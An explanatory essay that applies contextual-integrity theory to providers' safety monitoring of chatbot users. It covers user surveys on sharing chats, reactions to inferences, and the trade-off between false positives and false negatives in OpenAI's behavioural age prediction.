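# Privacy costs of monitoring AI users for safety

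## What is safety monitoring of AI users, and how can we judge its effect on privacy?

Safety monitoring is the analysis of what people write to an AI service, or how they use it, to prevent harm to them or to others. The provider, which is the company that runs the service and holds its records, does this mostly with automated tools. For example, a program may sort each message sent to a chatbot as harmless or as a possible threat. Other checks use behavioural telemetry, which includes records of how a person uses the service, such as times, frequency and topics, and what the provider infers from those records.

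This kind of monitoring may prevent a suicide or an attack. It also lets a company examine conversations about health, money or relationships for purposes other than responding to the user. Whether that wrongs the people involved depends on what privacy is. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed a theory called contextual integrity, which lets an analyst assess each flow of information separately.

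### What a provider can record

Privacy policies are the clearest guide to what data providers hold. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collects users' messages and uploads, including files, images, audio and video, along with data from any outside service they connect, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also holds account details such as name, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It automatically receives an internet address, a device identifier and the date and time of each request from the user's browser or device. Its "usage data" covers the features people use, the types of content they engage with and the people they interact with. OpenAI also receives some information from "security and safety partners" and from advertisers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, collected a similar range of content and technical data under its *Privacy Policy* (2025),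 which it has since replaced. Since July 2026 it may also ask users to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

A provider could learn more by combining data than a list of the separate items suggests. Several hundred time stamps could reveal when a person sleeps, whether they log in during school hours, and whether their use has climbed sharply since a particular week. Topics that recur across months of chats could point to an illness or a failing marriage that the user never mentioned outright. Such conclusions are inferences, meaning information about a person that the person did not supply. OpenAI states in its policy that it estimates users' ages, which is one such inference. It also states there that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but the scope of that promise depends on which data count as sensitive.

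A company may keep a chat for safety reasons after the user deletes it. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep content longer to deal with fraud and abuse, and it may retain the data of an account it has banned. Monitoring systems also flag some chats and accounts, which means they automatically mark them for further action or human review. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic detached flagged chats from the user's identifier before training its safety systems on them, but it reserved the right to reconnect the two if it needed to enforce its rules against the person responsible.

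Users often supply more than their task requires. Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Users From Themselves*, had a language model examine 11,305 single-exchange conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They found that in 2,849 of them, about a quarter, users clearly disclosed sensitive details that the request did not need. Their standard was strict, since one of their examples is a request for a valentine's poem that names the user's wife and baby daughter, and those names are arguably the point of the poem. But the examples also show how readily people write about somebody else, such as an acquaintance's son with diabetes, who has no account and no say in what is shared about him.

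Providers use these records for several protective purposes. They estimate age so that children and teenagers get a version of the service meant for them. They look for signs that a user may come to harm, and OpenAI can alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager. They also look for abuse, including the sexual exploitation of children, and for planned violence, which they may report to the authorities. Finally, they look for fraud, hacking and other misuse of the service itself, for which OpenAI reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged" on its platforms. That wording does not limit monitoring to users under suspicion, so nearly everyone whose messages it covers will have done nothing wrong.

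### Privacy as appropriate flow

Contextual integrity began as a response to surveillance that older theories of privacy handled badly. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, considered the monitoring of people in public places and online, which many people object to even though the information collected is often neither secret nor sensitive. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of distinct spheres, each with its own standards of justice. She argued that each sphere also has norms for information, and that a practice that breaks them violates privacy even if the facts were in plain view. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, expanded the theory and argued that people care most that information flows appropriately. She described the right to privacy as neither a right to control personal information nor a right to have access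 to it restricted.

A context in this sense is an area of social life, such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Each context has norms about who may learn what. Nissenbaum (2019) points out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that people feel betrayed when a friend tells others the details of their troubled marriage, but expect a lawyer to disclose educational credentials and a tax office to demand a statement of earnings. These norms may be legally binding or just commonly understood.

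Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy, so users do not lose privacy merely by sending a message, and a safety check does not necessarily trade privacy for protection. Monitoring that stays within the norms takes no privacy from users, even when it serves security. However, a provider cannot excuse an inappropriate flow on the ground that the user had already disclosed the information to somebody. Blocking a flow can also violate privacy. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, note that on this theory it would violate privacy if patients somehow became unable to tell their doctors about their health. Monitoring that frightened people out of seeking help would be open to a similar objection.

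If privacy is control, it depends on the individual's choice. In practice this usually means "notice and choice", where a company respects privacy if it publishes a policy and the user either accepts it or goes elsewhere. OpenAI has notified its users that it monitors content, so by this test its monitoring raises little privacy concern. Nissenbaum objects that the test is purely procedural, because any practice can pass it. She treats consent as one of many conditions that may govern a flow of information. She cites the case of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained data about Facebook users. The public was angry about who had received the data as well as about the missing consent. Consent still matters, and it weighed heavily with the 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

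### Writing a flow and a norm

To compare a flow with a norm, an analyst needs five facts about it, which the theory calls parameters. They are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is a transmission principle, and so are confidentiality, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity. Benthall and Cummings write the five as an ordered list, or tuple:

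(s, r, u, a, t)

Here s is the sender, r the recipient, u the subject, a the type of information (called an attribute in the paper) and t the transmission principle. In the paper's example, a primary care physician (s) may send a specialist (r) a patient's (u) medical record (a) when the patient requests a referral (t). If the recipient were an advertiser, or if the record were sent in return for a payment instead of at the patient's request, the norm would no longer cover the flow, although the record would be the same.

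Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because leaving one out can hide what changed. A street camera, for example, changes the transmission principle, because people can no longer see who is looking at them as they could on an ordinary street. Defenders of street cameras often argue that anybody could have seen the passers-by anyway, but that shows only that the type of information is the same.

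Norms can then take the form of rules over such tuples. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a group that included Nissenbaum, expressed parts of the theory in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before and after what. They divided norms into positive ones, which allow a flow, and negative ones, which disallow it. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, explain the two forms. A positive norm means that information may pass *if* a condition holds. A negative norm means that it may pass *only if* a condition holds. Let θ describe the sender, recipient, subject and contents, and let ψ be a requirement about past or future events, such as an earlier request or a duty to keep the information confidential. Then the forms are:

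- positive norm: θ ∧ ψ (the flow fits the description, and the requirement holds)
- negative norm: θ → ψ (if the flow fits the description, the requirement must hold)

A disclosure complies when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. θ fixes the first four entries of the tuple, and ψ corresponds to t.

Suppose a provider adopts two norms for its chats. The positive norm is that it may pass a message to a human reviewer if a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, has flagged it. The negative norm is that it may pass a message to the police only if a reviewer has judged the danger to be serious. Sending a flagged message to a reviewer complies with these norms, but sending it straight from the classifier to the police does not, since no reviewer has looked at it. Even if a reviewer has judged the danger to be serious, sending the message to the police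 still does not comply, because the negative norm sets a condition for police reports without permitting them. The provider needs another positive norm that authorises those reports.

The logic therefore forbids by default any flow that no positive norm permits. Nissenbaum's own wording is looser, and a flow may count as appropriate as long as it does not contravene the norms. In health care this difference may seldom matter, because there are so many written rules. For *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted the clauses of the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information, and worked with 269 that permit a flow and 40 that forbid one. Conversation with a general-purpose chatbot is much newer, and Ngong and colleagues describe establishing privacy norms as an open problem. Where there are few norms, the choice of default can by itself determine whether a flow counts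 as appropriate.

Another weakness of the tuple, and one that matters for safety monitoring, is that it has no entry for what the recipient does with the information. DeYoung and colleagues had to add purposes to the earlier logic before they could express the HIPAA clause on treatment, payment and health care operations. Datta, who worked on both formalisations, urged Nissenbaum to add "use" as a parameter, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. Until analysts settle on a sixth entry, they can write the purpose into the transmission principle as a condition, such as "for safety review only". If a provider omits such a condition, the recipient's later uses are unregulated, even if the provider has specified everything else carefully.

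### Two steps of judgement

An analyst who applies the theory first describes the new practice using the five parameters and compares it with existing norms. If any parameter differs from what those norms prescribe, the practice is a violation on its face. Nissenbaum's hypothetical example is a priest who reveals a confession to a third party. At this stage the analyst presumes in favour of the established norm, because it probably reflects a settlement between many interests.

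The second step is to ask whether the presumption should be overridden. Nissenbaum proposes comparing how well the old norm and the new practice serve the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as freedom of thought, and the purposes of the context. In health care, for example, confidentiality serves the purpose of medicine because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers them and others. But reporting an infectious disease to public health officials may also serve that purpose, even against the patient's wishes.

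Critics could reply that many norms are entrenched because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum concedes that this may be so and hopes the second step will expose it. The first step poses a more practical problem for chatbots because it requires an established practice for comparison. People use the same chat window as a search engine, a tutor, a diary and a confidant, which have very different norms. Nissenbaum now accepts that many new practices have no reasonable precursor, and holds that an analyst may then map the flow of information and go directly to interests, values and purposes. This keeps the theory usable, but it loses its most distinctive safeguard because, without an established norm, the provider has no presumption to overcome.

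### The angry message

A user who is furious and cannot sleep tells a chatbot at 2 a.m. that a colleague humiliated them in a meeting and that they would like to see the colleague get hurt. The table traces this message through four flows. The last two happen only if a person or an automated system flags it as alarming.

| Flow | Sender (s) | Recipient (r) | Subject (u) | Type of information (a) | Transmission principle (t) |
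|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the model | The user | The chatbot model, which the provider runs | The user and the colleague | An account of anger, with the time of writing | To get a reply |
| To a classifier | The provider's chat system | The provider's classifier | The same two people | The same message | Automatic check of all messages |
| To a reviewer | The provider's detection system | An employee or contractor | The same two, now as possible attacker and possible target | The message, a "possible threat" flag, perhaps earlier chats | Only after a flag |
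| To the police | The provider | Police officers | The same two | The message, the reviewer's judgement, the user's name and contact details | The provider's own decision that the danger is serious |

In the first flow, the user chooses to send the information and knows roughly why. The colleague has no say in this, but people have long complained about each other behind their backs, and few would call that a breach of privacy in itself.

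How we describe passing a message to the classifier depends on whether the model and the classifier count as separate recipients. If they do, the sender, recipient and transmission principle all change. If the provider counts as a single actor, the information has not moved and only the transmission principle changes, because the company received the message in order to answer it and now examines it for danger. Providers can reasonably point out that no human has seen the message. That would nearly settle the matter if privacy meant secrecy, but under contextual integrity the new transmission principle still needs a norm to support it.

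In the third flow, a person reads the message. This changes the recipient and also the type of information, because the reviewer receives the flag as well. "Possible threat" is a claim about the user that the user never made, and some of these claims will be false, since many people who write this way are only venting. Nissenbaum discusses a parallel case in which the American retailer Target inferred from purchase records which customers were pregnant. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy should govern that inference, however the company reached it. Companies tend to assume instead that they may hold such an inference on the same terms as the purchase records they legitimately hold. By Nissenbaum's reasoning, the norms that fit the flag are those for accusing someone of planning violence, which are stricter than the norms for hearing a complaint about work.

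The theory gives less help with the hour of the message. Nissenbaum admits that its norms do not apply at all to raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare location coordinates, because these appear to have no meaning on their own. "02:00" is almost such a signal. It becomes meaningful when the provider compares it with forty other nights, after already collecting it. Much behavioural telemetry is like this, so an analyst who examines only the collection of each item could miss the point at which a privacy norm begins to apply.

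The report to the police takes the information out of the context in which the user shared it. The recipient can now question or arrest the user, and the information now includes the user's identity. The transmission principle matters as much. A referral is a report that a provider makes on its own initiative rather than in response to a legal demand. In the United States, a judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant, whereas a referral rests on the company's own judgement. OpenAI allows itself to share personal data with government authorities to protect the safety of the public. It also allows itself to do so where it determines "in our sole discretion" that somebody has violated its terms, its policies or the law, which is a much wider ground than danger to life.

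How far each flow departs from established norms depends on whether we compare the AI to a diary or to a friend. Compared with a diary, everything after the writing is a departure. The order of concern is less obvious if the comparison is a friend. A friend who heard this at 2 a.m. and took it seriously might well warn somebody, perhaps even the police, so the last and gravest flow has a precedent of sorts. The classifier has no such precedent, because no friend screens the remarks of millions of people for signs of violence. An analyst who looked only at the severity of each disclosure would overlook this departure, since the classifier exposes the user least of the three onward flows.

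The colleague further complicates the comparison. They have not accepted any terms of service, probably do not know that the message exists, and appear in a company's records as the possible target of a crime. They have a claim to privacy because the information is about them, which counts against sharing it, but they also have the strongest interest of anyone in the police hearing it, because they are the person who might be hurt.

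## Which uses of their chats do people accept?

An analyst needs to know the existing norms to judge a flow against them. Few laws or professional codes record these norms for chatbots, so researchers mostly ask users. A broad question, such as whether people mind companies sharing their data, is of little use because it doesn't specify who receives the data or on what terms, and respondents fill in those details differently.

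Many researchers therefore use factorial vignettes, which are short scenarios built from a template with several blanks. They fill every blank at random from a list of options, ask each respondent to rate many versions, and estimate how much the ratings change when only one blank changes. Nissenbaum cites two large studies of this kind that she wrote with Kirsten Martin, in which people's privacy expectations varied with all five parameters of a flow.

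### What ChatGPT users judged appropriate

Tran and colleagues used this method in their 2025 survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Each respondent read 30 scenarios in which their conversations went to somebody else, and rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The template had seven blanks:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, a big technology company, an insurer or a government agency
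- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, such as improving the product, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism
- the conversations involved (all of them, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions)
- whether the user was asked for consent, merely informed, or not informed
- whether the conversations were anonymous
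- whether personally identifying information had been removed

To separate the effects of these factors, Tran and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model to the 9,000 ratings on each scale:

y_ij = β_0 + Σ_k β_k x_ijk + u_i + ε_ij

Here y_ij is person i's rating of scenario j, and x_ijk is 1 if the scenario contains option k and 0 otherwise. β_0 is the rating of a baseline scenario, and β_k is the number of points by which option k changes that rating. u_i accounts for person i's tendency to rate everything high or low, and ε_ij is the remaining variation. In the baseline scenario, a hospital in the United States receives all the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user has agreed in advance, and the conversations are anonymous and free of identifying details.

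| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness (points) | Concern (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User not informed | −4.15 | +2.42 | Both |
| User informed but not asked | −0.37 | +0.23 | Neither |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 | Appropriateness only |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 | Both |
| Government agency as recipient | −0.23 | +0.69 | Neither |
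| Big technology company as recipient | +1.28 | +0.18 | Neither |
| Fighting terrorism as purpose | −1.41 | +0.50 | Neither |
| Personalised advertising as purpose | −0.71 | +0.08 | Neither |
| Health conversations only | −0.44 | +1.26 | Neither |

Only the three safeguards (consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details) had detectable effects, and these were small. The baseline scenario, which included all three, scored 41.4 for appropriateness, and removing them lowers the estimate to about 34. The largest effect was 4.15 points, about an eighth of the ratings' standard deviation of 31 points. Most respondents seem to have disliked having their chats shared, whatever the terms.

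Tran and colleagues conclude that users care about being asked in advance, but their estimates support only the narrower claim that users care about being told. Respondents rated being informed almost the same as being asked, and ratings dropped when nobody had told them. The published t-value for this comparison does not fit the other figures in its row, but the ratings of concern follow the same pattern. The result may not extend to the privacy policies through which providers inform users, because respondents read in plain words that they had been informed, and few users get such a clear statement from a long policy.

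The lack of any effect from the recipient is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as essential. The analysis may partly explain this result, because the model estimates each recipient's average effect across all purposes. A hospital that assesses mental health and a hospital that personalises advertising count towards the same average, so if people approved of the first and objected to the second, the two reactions would cancel out. Contextual integrity predicts that people react to such combinations of recipient and purpose. The template allows 10,080 scenarios, more than the number of ratings on each scale. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false findings.

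None of the scenarios involved the police or a provider's own safety monitoring. The closest options were a government agency as the recipient and fighting terrorism as the purpose, and a random draw would have paired them in only about 160 of the 9,000 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the terrorism purpose runs from about −3.6 to +0.8 points of appropriateness, so on average respondents did not find a use much more appropriate because it served security. However, no scenario described someone in immediate danger, or company software that checked a chat without passing it to anyone. A referral to the police would also lack the safeguards respondents valued, since it has to identify the user and the provider does not normally ask the user first.

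In another part of the survey, respondents sorted 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these chats more sensitive than emails and social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as browsing history.

They were also unwilling, on average, to trade other data for a better chatbot. Asked whether they would give up data for a premium subscription worth $200 a month, they rated their willingness, on a 100-point scale where 50 is neutral, at 24.7 for email, 26.7 for access to their device and 36.8 for search history. The exception was chat history, at 61.1, perhaps because people feel that the chatbot company already has it, or that using it to improve the chatbot is close to the reason they supplied it. They were much less willing to let their chats improve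 content moderation on their social media (32.6), the closest the survey came to a protective use. Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their study plan, so the answers are weaker evidence than the vignette responses.

People do mention recipients when researchers ask more open questions. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half of the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations. Nine of the women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried about government access to chats about sexual and reproductive health, including abortion. They feared that certain keywords or the user's location could get a chat flagged as criminal. These small qualitative studies cannot show how common such fears are, but the women in the second study feared something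 very close to a safety flag, which the vignettes left out.

### Reactions to inferences

The vignettes covered what users had typed. Safety monitoring also depends on what a provider infers from that text. Two 2026 studies tested how people react to such inferences about themselves.

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, extracts factual observations and uses a language model to draw inferences from them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users examined the results and each picked six inferences that stood out. The tool then added the six it scored as most sensitive among the rest. One person had only eleven inferences, so the total was 215. Participants were more curious than upset, and their mean comfort was 3.97 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

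Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had a mean comfort of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected and 4.82 for those that were neither. When one participant read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference but had not expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

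In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, comfort varied widely with who used an inference and for what purpose. Mean comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target advertisements, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Participants rated the same inference for all three uses, which made the contrast easy to see, whereas the respondents of Tran and colleagues saw the recipient as one of seven details. Each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so the ratings do not show whether the recipient or the purpose made the difference. They also do not show that people would accept the platform's use of an inference for safety, because the only platform use in the study was improving conversations, which helps the user.

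*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. The 465 American participants installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, location and ten photos. Language models then generated five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of these as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Some were very personal, such as a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the name of the medication.

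Radway and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones, whereas an earlier study of Google's advertising profiles had found the opposite. Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The overall relationship was weak, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.263 between accuracy and comfort, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. When participants disliked an accurate inference, 65.3% of their explanations mentioned that the subject was sensitive.

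In the smaller study, too, participants were more often uncomfortable with inferences they judged inaccurate (22 of roughly 34) than with those they judged accurate (15 of 166). In one case, the tool took a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the user.

If these reactions carry over to safety monitoring, users would especially dislike being wrongly flagged as possible attackers, because the inference would be inaccurate, sensitive and probably surprising. That is a large extrapolation, though, because neither study told people that anyone would act against them because of an inference. One participant in the smartphone study was pleased that the software had overestimated their career, but no one is likely to be pleased by a suspicion of violence.

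### Does contextual integrity cover inferred information?

Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, argue that Nissenbaum's theory covers only data with an evident meaning, such as a person's stated age, and leaves out whatever a company infers from other data. If they are right, the theory misses a large share of modern privacy violations, since AI services make inferences constantly. They propose defining privacy as protection against harms from the use of personal data, whether the user supplied the data or the company inferred it.

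They tried out their definition on 400 college and university students. Each student considered an AI system that infers personal attributes and uses them either to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose whom to hire, then judged how likely 14 harms were for six kinds of data. Most students did not consider personality inherently private, but they expected its use to lead to bias and stereotyping. This supports the claim that people fear harm even from data they do not consider private. But the students thought that using inferred motivation or creativity would be harmful in education and not in hiring. A defender of contextual integrity would expect judgements about the same information to differ by context.

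Nissenbaum had already replied to the objection in 2019 with the metaphor of a "data food chain", in which companies use lower-order data, such as weight and step counts, to produce higher-order data, such as a prediction of heart disease. The reply extends the argument about Target and pregnancy to inferences in general. For example, if the norm is that Facebook may learn a person's sexual orientation only when the person posts it, Facebook breaks that norm by inferring it from the person's network of friends.

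Nissenbaum compares a sensitive inference drawn from harmless data to a bomb made from fertiliser. Harmless ingredients don't excuse the bomb, and its danger can justify controls on fertiliser sales. Similarly, the sensitivity of an inference can justify tighter rules for the data behind it. The United States, for example, restricted the use of Social Security numbers once it became clear how much identity fraud they enabled.

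This answers Gajavalli and colleagues' version of the objection well. They appear to conflate inferred facts with raw signals such as mouse clicks. The theory's norms don't cover the signals, but they do cover an inferred illness, which is still information about health. They also object that a theory built on norms cannot fault an established practice, but this overlooks the theory's second step, which can override an entrenched norm.

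The reply works less well for categories companies invent. Data brokers, for example, label older, less educated rural people with low net worth "rural everlasting". Nissenbaum would treat this label like a natural category, because companies use both to single people out for different treatment. But no established norm governs who may know that a person is "rural everlasting", so the analyst has to weigh interests and values without one. Safety monitoring produces inferences about both familiar and invented categories. People have firm views about accusing somebody of planning an attack, but probably none about a risk score computed from the timing and frequency of their chats. Software can also sort people by their vulnerabilities without using any concept a person could name, a possibility Nissenbaum mentions but sets aside as speculative.

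Nissenbaum offers principles for raw signals, but no solution. Under these principles, companies should open to inspection any practice that derives sensitive facts from innocuous data, and should have to show that the results cause no harm. Nissenbaum also concedes that there is now too much data for anyone to protect privacy by checking data flows one at a time.

Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Defense to Advocacy* that contextual integrity presupposes that people can recognise the context they are in, and that hidden inferences take this ability away. For example, a shopper may believe they are just buying something while the retailer's system infers their state of health. This seems mistaken as a criticism of the definition, since a doctor who gossips about a patient breaches confidentiality whether or not the patient finds out. It is stronger as a point about enforcement,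 because people cannot object to an inference they do not know about. Hidden inferences also affect surveys, because respondents have no settled expectations about inferences they have never imagined.

### What surveys cannot show

People's views about chatbots are recent and easily changed. More than half of Tran and colleagues' respondents had started using ChatGPT only in 2024, a year before the survey. About half of Monteiro and colleagues' participants found the idea of outside tools acting on their behalf too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and the researchers describe preferences about such tools as an early signal. Before and after a study that took 33 minutes on average, Radway and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be sharing phone data with an app. Comfort fell for every type of data, most of all for photos. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that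 some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. Even so, a provider that cites users' acceptance of monitoring should be able to say how much those users knew about it.

People's behaviour also differs from their stated views. Most of Tran and colleagues' respondents called chats sensitive and doubted that they would stay private, yet 47% discussed health with ChatGPT and about 27% used it for mental health support. Gajavalli and colleagues argue that such behaviour doesn't show that people care less about privacy than they claim, because they can hardly avoid digital services that require disclosure. Contextual integrity also suggests that people can tell a chatbot about an illness and still object if anyone else hears of it, just as they confide in doctors and expect confidentiality. Behaviour is therefore poor evidence that users accept monitoring, though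 it is also poor evidence that they reject it, since they keep using services whose policies announce it.

Even if most users consistently and sincerely accepted a flow of information, that would not make it right. The people with the most to lose may be few, and an average hides their views. When an AI system in education inferred a disability, women in the student survey expected all 14 harms more strongly than men did. One of the 18 ChatGPT users objected to an inference about legal records connected with gender identity, citing the political climate. If most users approved of sending certain chats to the police, the approval would come mainly from people who expect never to be reported.

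Even if most respondents disliked monitoring, that would not settle the question either, because the surveys asked only people who use these services. They did not ask the angry user's colleague, who might be the target of an attack, or the relatives and friends who appear in other people's data, even though about a quarter of the inferences in the smartphone study concerned "the user or someone close to them".

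## What does it cost to infer a user's age from behaviour?

A provider that infers age from behaviour has to analyse how all its users behave, because it doesn't know in advance which of them are children. On a general-purpose chatbot, most of those users will be adults. The analysis affects their privacy even though age itself seems to be one of the least sensitive things a provider could infer, since people write it on forms and strangers can often guess it to within a few years.

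Age inference means estimating a user's age from behaviour and account data, while age verification means checking it against evidence the user supplies, such as an identity document. OpenAI infers age on ChatGPT's consumer plans and offers verification to adults who dispute the result.

### From signals to the teen service

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its user is typically active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. A help page from late 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the "general topics you talk about".

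Both lists give only examples, and "usage patterns" could have included topics from the start, so the lists don't show that OpenAI started using topics in between. OpenAI also said in January that it would learn from the rollout which signals improve accuracy and refine the model, so users can't treat any published list as final. The mention of topics matters for privacy because a topic comes from what the user wrote, whereas a provider can read log-in times and the age of an account from its server records without opening a chat.

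OpenAI may treat an account as a minor's based on its age prediction, even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. An account that has long had the adult service can also lose it if a new prediction classifies the user as a minor. OpenAI said in January that it defaults to the safer experience when the model is unsure or lacks information.

An account that OpenAI classes as a minor's stays active but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI began rolling out this version globally on 18 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). It may reduce graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also limits some features and shows no advertisements. Parents who have linked their account can manage settings such as quiet hours but cannot read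 the chats.

After both the analysis and the move, the user receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. Users whom the model classifies as adults get no such message, but they can look up their age category in the settings.

An adult who wants the full service back verifies their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It checks the date of birth on the document and compares the photo with the selfie. Users may cover the document's number before uploading it. Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the result is 18 or over, OpenAI lifts the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age.

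Other AI companies handle age differently. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to ask users to confirm their age or identity, and users who are asked at least know that a check is taking place. Meta, which runs AI chatbots as well as social networks, recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia, TechRepublic reports. OpenAI moves accounts to a milder service, which is a much smaller penalty than blocking them, so it can tolerate more mistakes than a company that blocks accounts.

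### How many people does it misjudge?

The best-known error rate comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's age-prediction system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would mistake about 12 million minors for adults. The figure emerged because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which it postponed indefinitely that month.

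The words "at times" suggest that the rate varied, and OpenAI may have improved the model since. On its help page, OpenAI says only that age prediction is "not perfect". The count of 100 million must also be an estimate, because OpenAI wouldn't need to predict age if it knew exactly which users were minors.

A miss rate also cannot show on its own how good a classifier is, because a system that flagged every user would miss no minors. To judge the classifier, we need the share of adults it wrongly flags, which The Decoder does not give.

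Classifiers of this kind usually give each account a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it treats the account as a minor's. Let M be the number of minors and A the number of adults. Let m be the share of minors the system misses (false negatives) and f the share of adults it wrongly flags (false positives). Then:

- minors missed = mM
- adults wrongly flagged = fA
- adults as a share of everyone flagged = fA / (fA + (1 − m)M)

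Suppose a system monitors 100 million minors and 800 million adults, and that it misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. It then catches 88 million minors and misses 12 million. It also flags 40 million adults, who make up 31% of the 128 million people flagged. Even a 5% error rate produces this many wrong flags because adults outnumber minors eight to one in this example.

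OpenAI could lower the threshold to miss fewer minors, but it would then flag more adults. The number of additional adults flagged depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. The table assumes that minors' and adults' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the distance between the curves set so that the second row matches the example above.

| Minors missed | Number missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
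|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 million | 1.6% | 13 million | 15% |
| 12% | 12 million | 5% | 40 million | 31% |
| 5% | 5 million | 12% | 96 million | 50% |
| 2% | 2 million | 22% | 177 million | 64% |

Under these assumptions, as the miss rate falls, the provider wrongly flags more adults for each additional minor it catches. Cutting the miss rate from 12% to 5% catches 7 million more minors and flags 56 million more adults, or eight adults for every minor. Cutting it from 5% to 2% flags about 27 more adults for every additional minor caught. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the provider has to separate the groups better, which usually means using more signals or more revealing ones, so greater accuracy tends to require more intrusion.

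The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a minor than to restrict an adult. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, C_m the harm of missing a minor and C_a the harm of restricting an adult. Flagging the account does less expected harm than leaving it alone when:

p > C_a / (C_a + C_m)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the provider should flag any account with more than a 10% chance of being a minor's. In the example, one user in nine (11%) is a minor, so the provider would flag even a user it knew nothing about. With these priorities, it makes sense to default to the safer experience when information is incomplete, as OpenAI does. The same reasoning supports the simpler policy of giving everyone the teen service until they prove they are adults. This would need no behavioural profiling, but it would push far more adults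 towards handing over a selfie or a document.

The harm from missing a minor, C_m, depends partly on the provider's own choices. If the adult and teen services were nearly the same, missing a minor would do little harm and a crude age estimate would be enough. Allowing erotic chats for adults would increase the harm, and so the pressure to collect better signals. OpenAI says that age prediction enables it to "treat adults like adults", so users give up some privacy for a more permissive adult service as well as for the protection of children.

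These figures also describe a single moment. OpenAI repeats its predictions, so the share of adults it flags at least once in a year would be higher than the share it flags on any given day. How much higher depends on whether the model keeps misclassifying the same people.

### Is behaviour a good guide to age?

Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, compared age inference with age verification, parental controls and estimates from a face or voice. They found no clear data on how well inference works. They rate the assurance it provides as low in their discussion and low to medium in their summary table. They doubt that behaviour can easily distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, and the same difficulty presumably applies between 17 and 18, the boundary OpenAI uses. An adult who is back at school and asks for help with algebra every afternoon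 might also look like a teenager.

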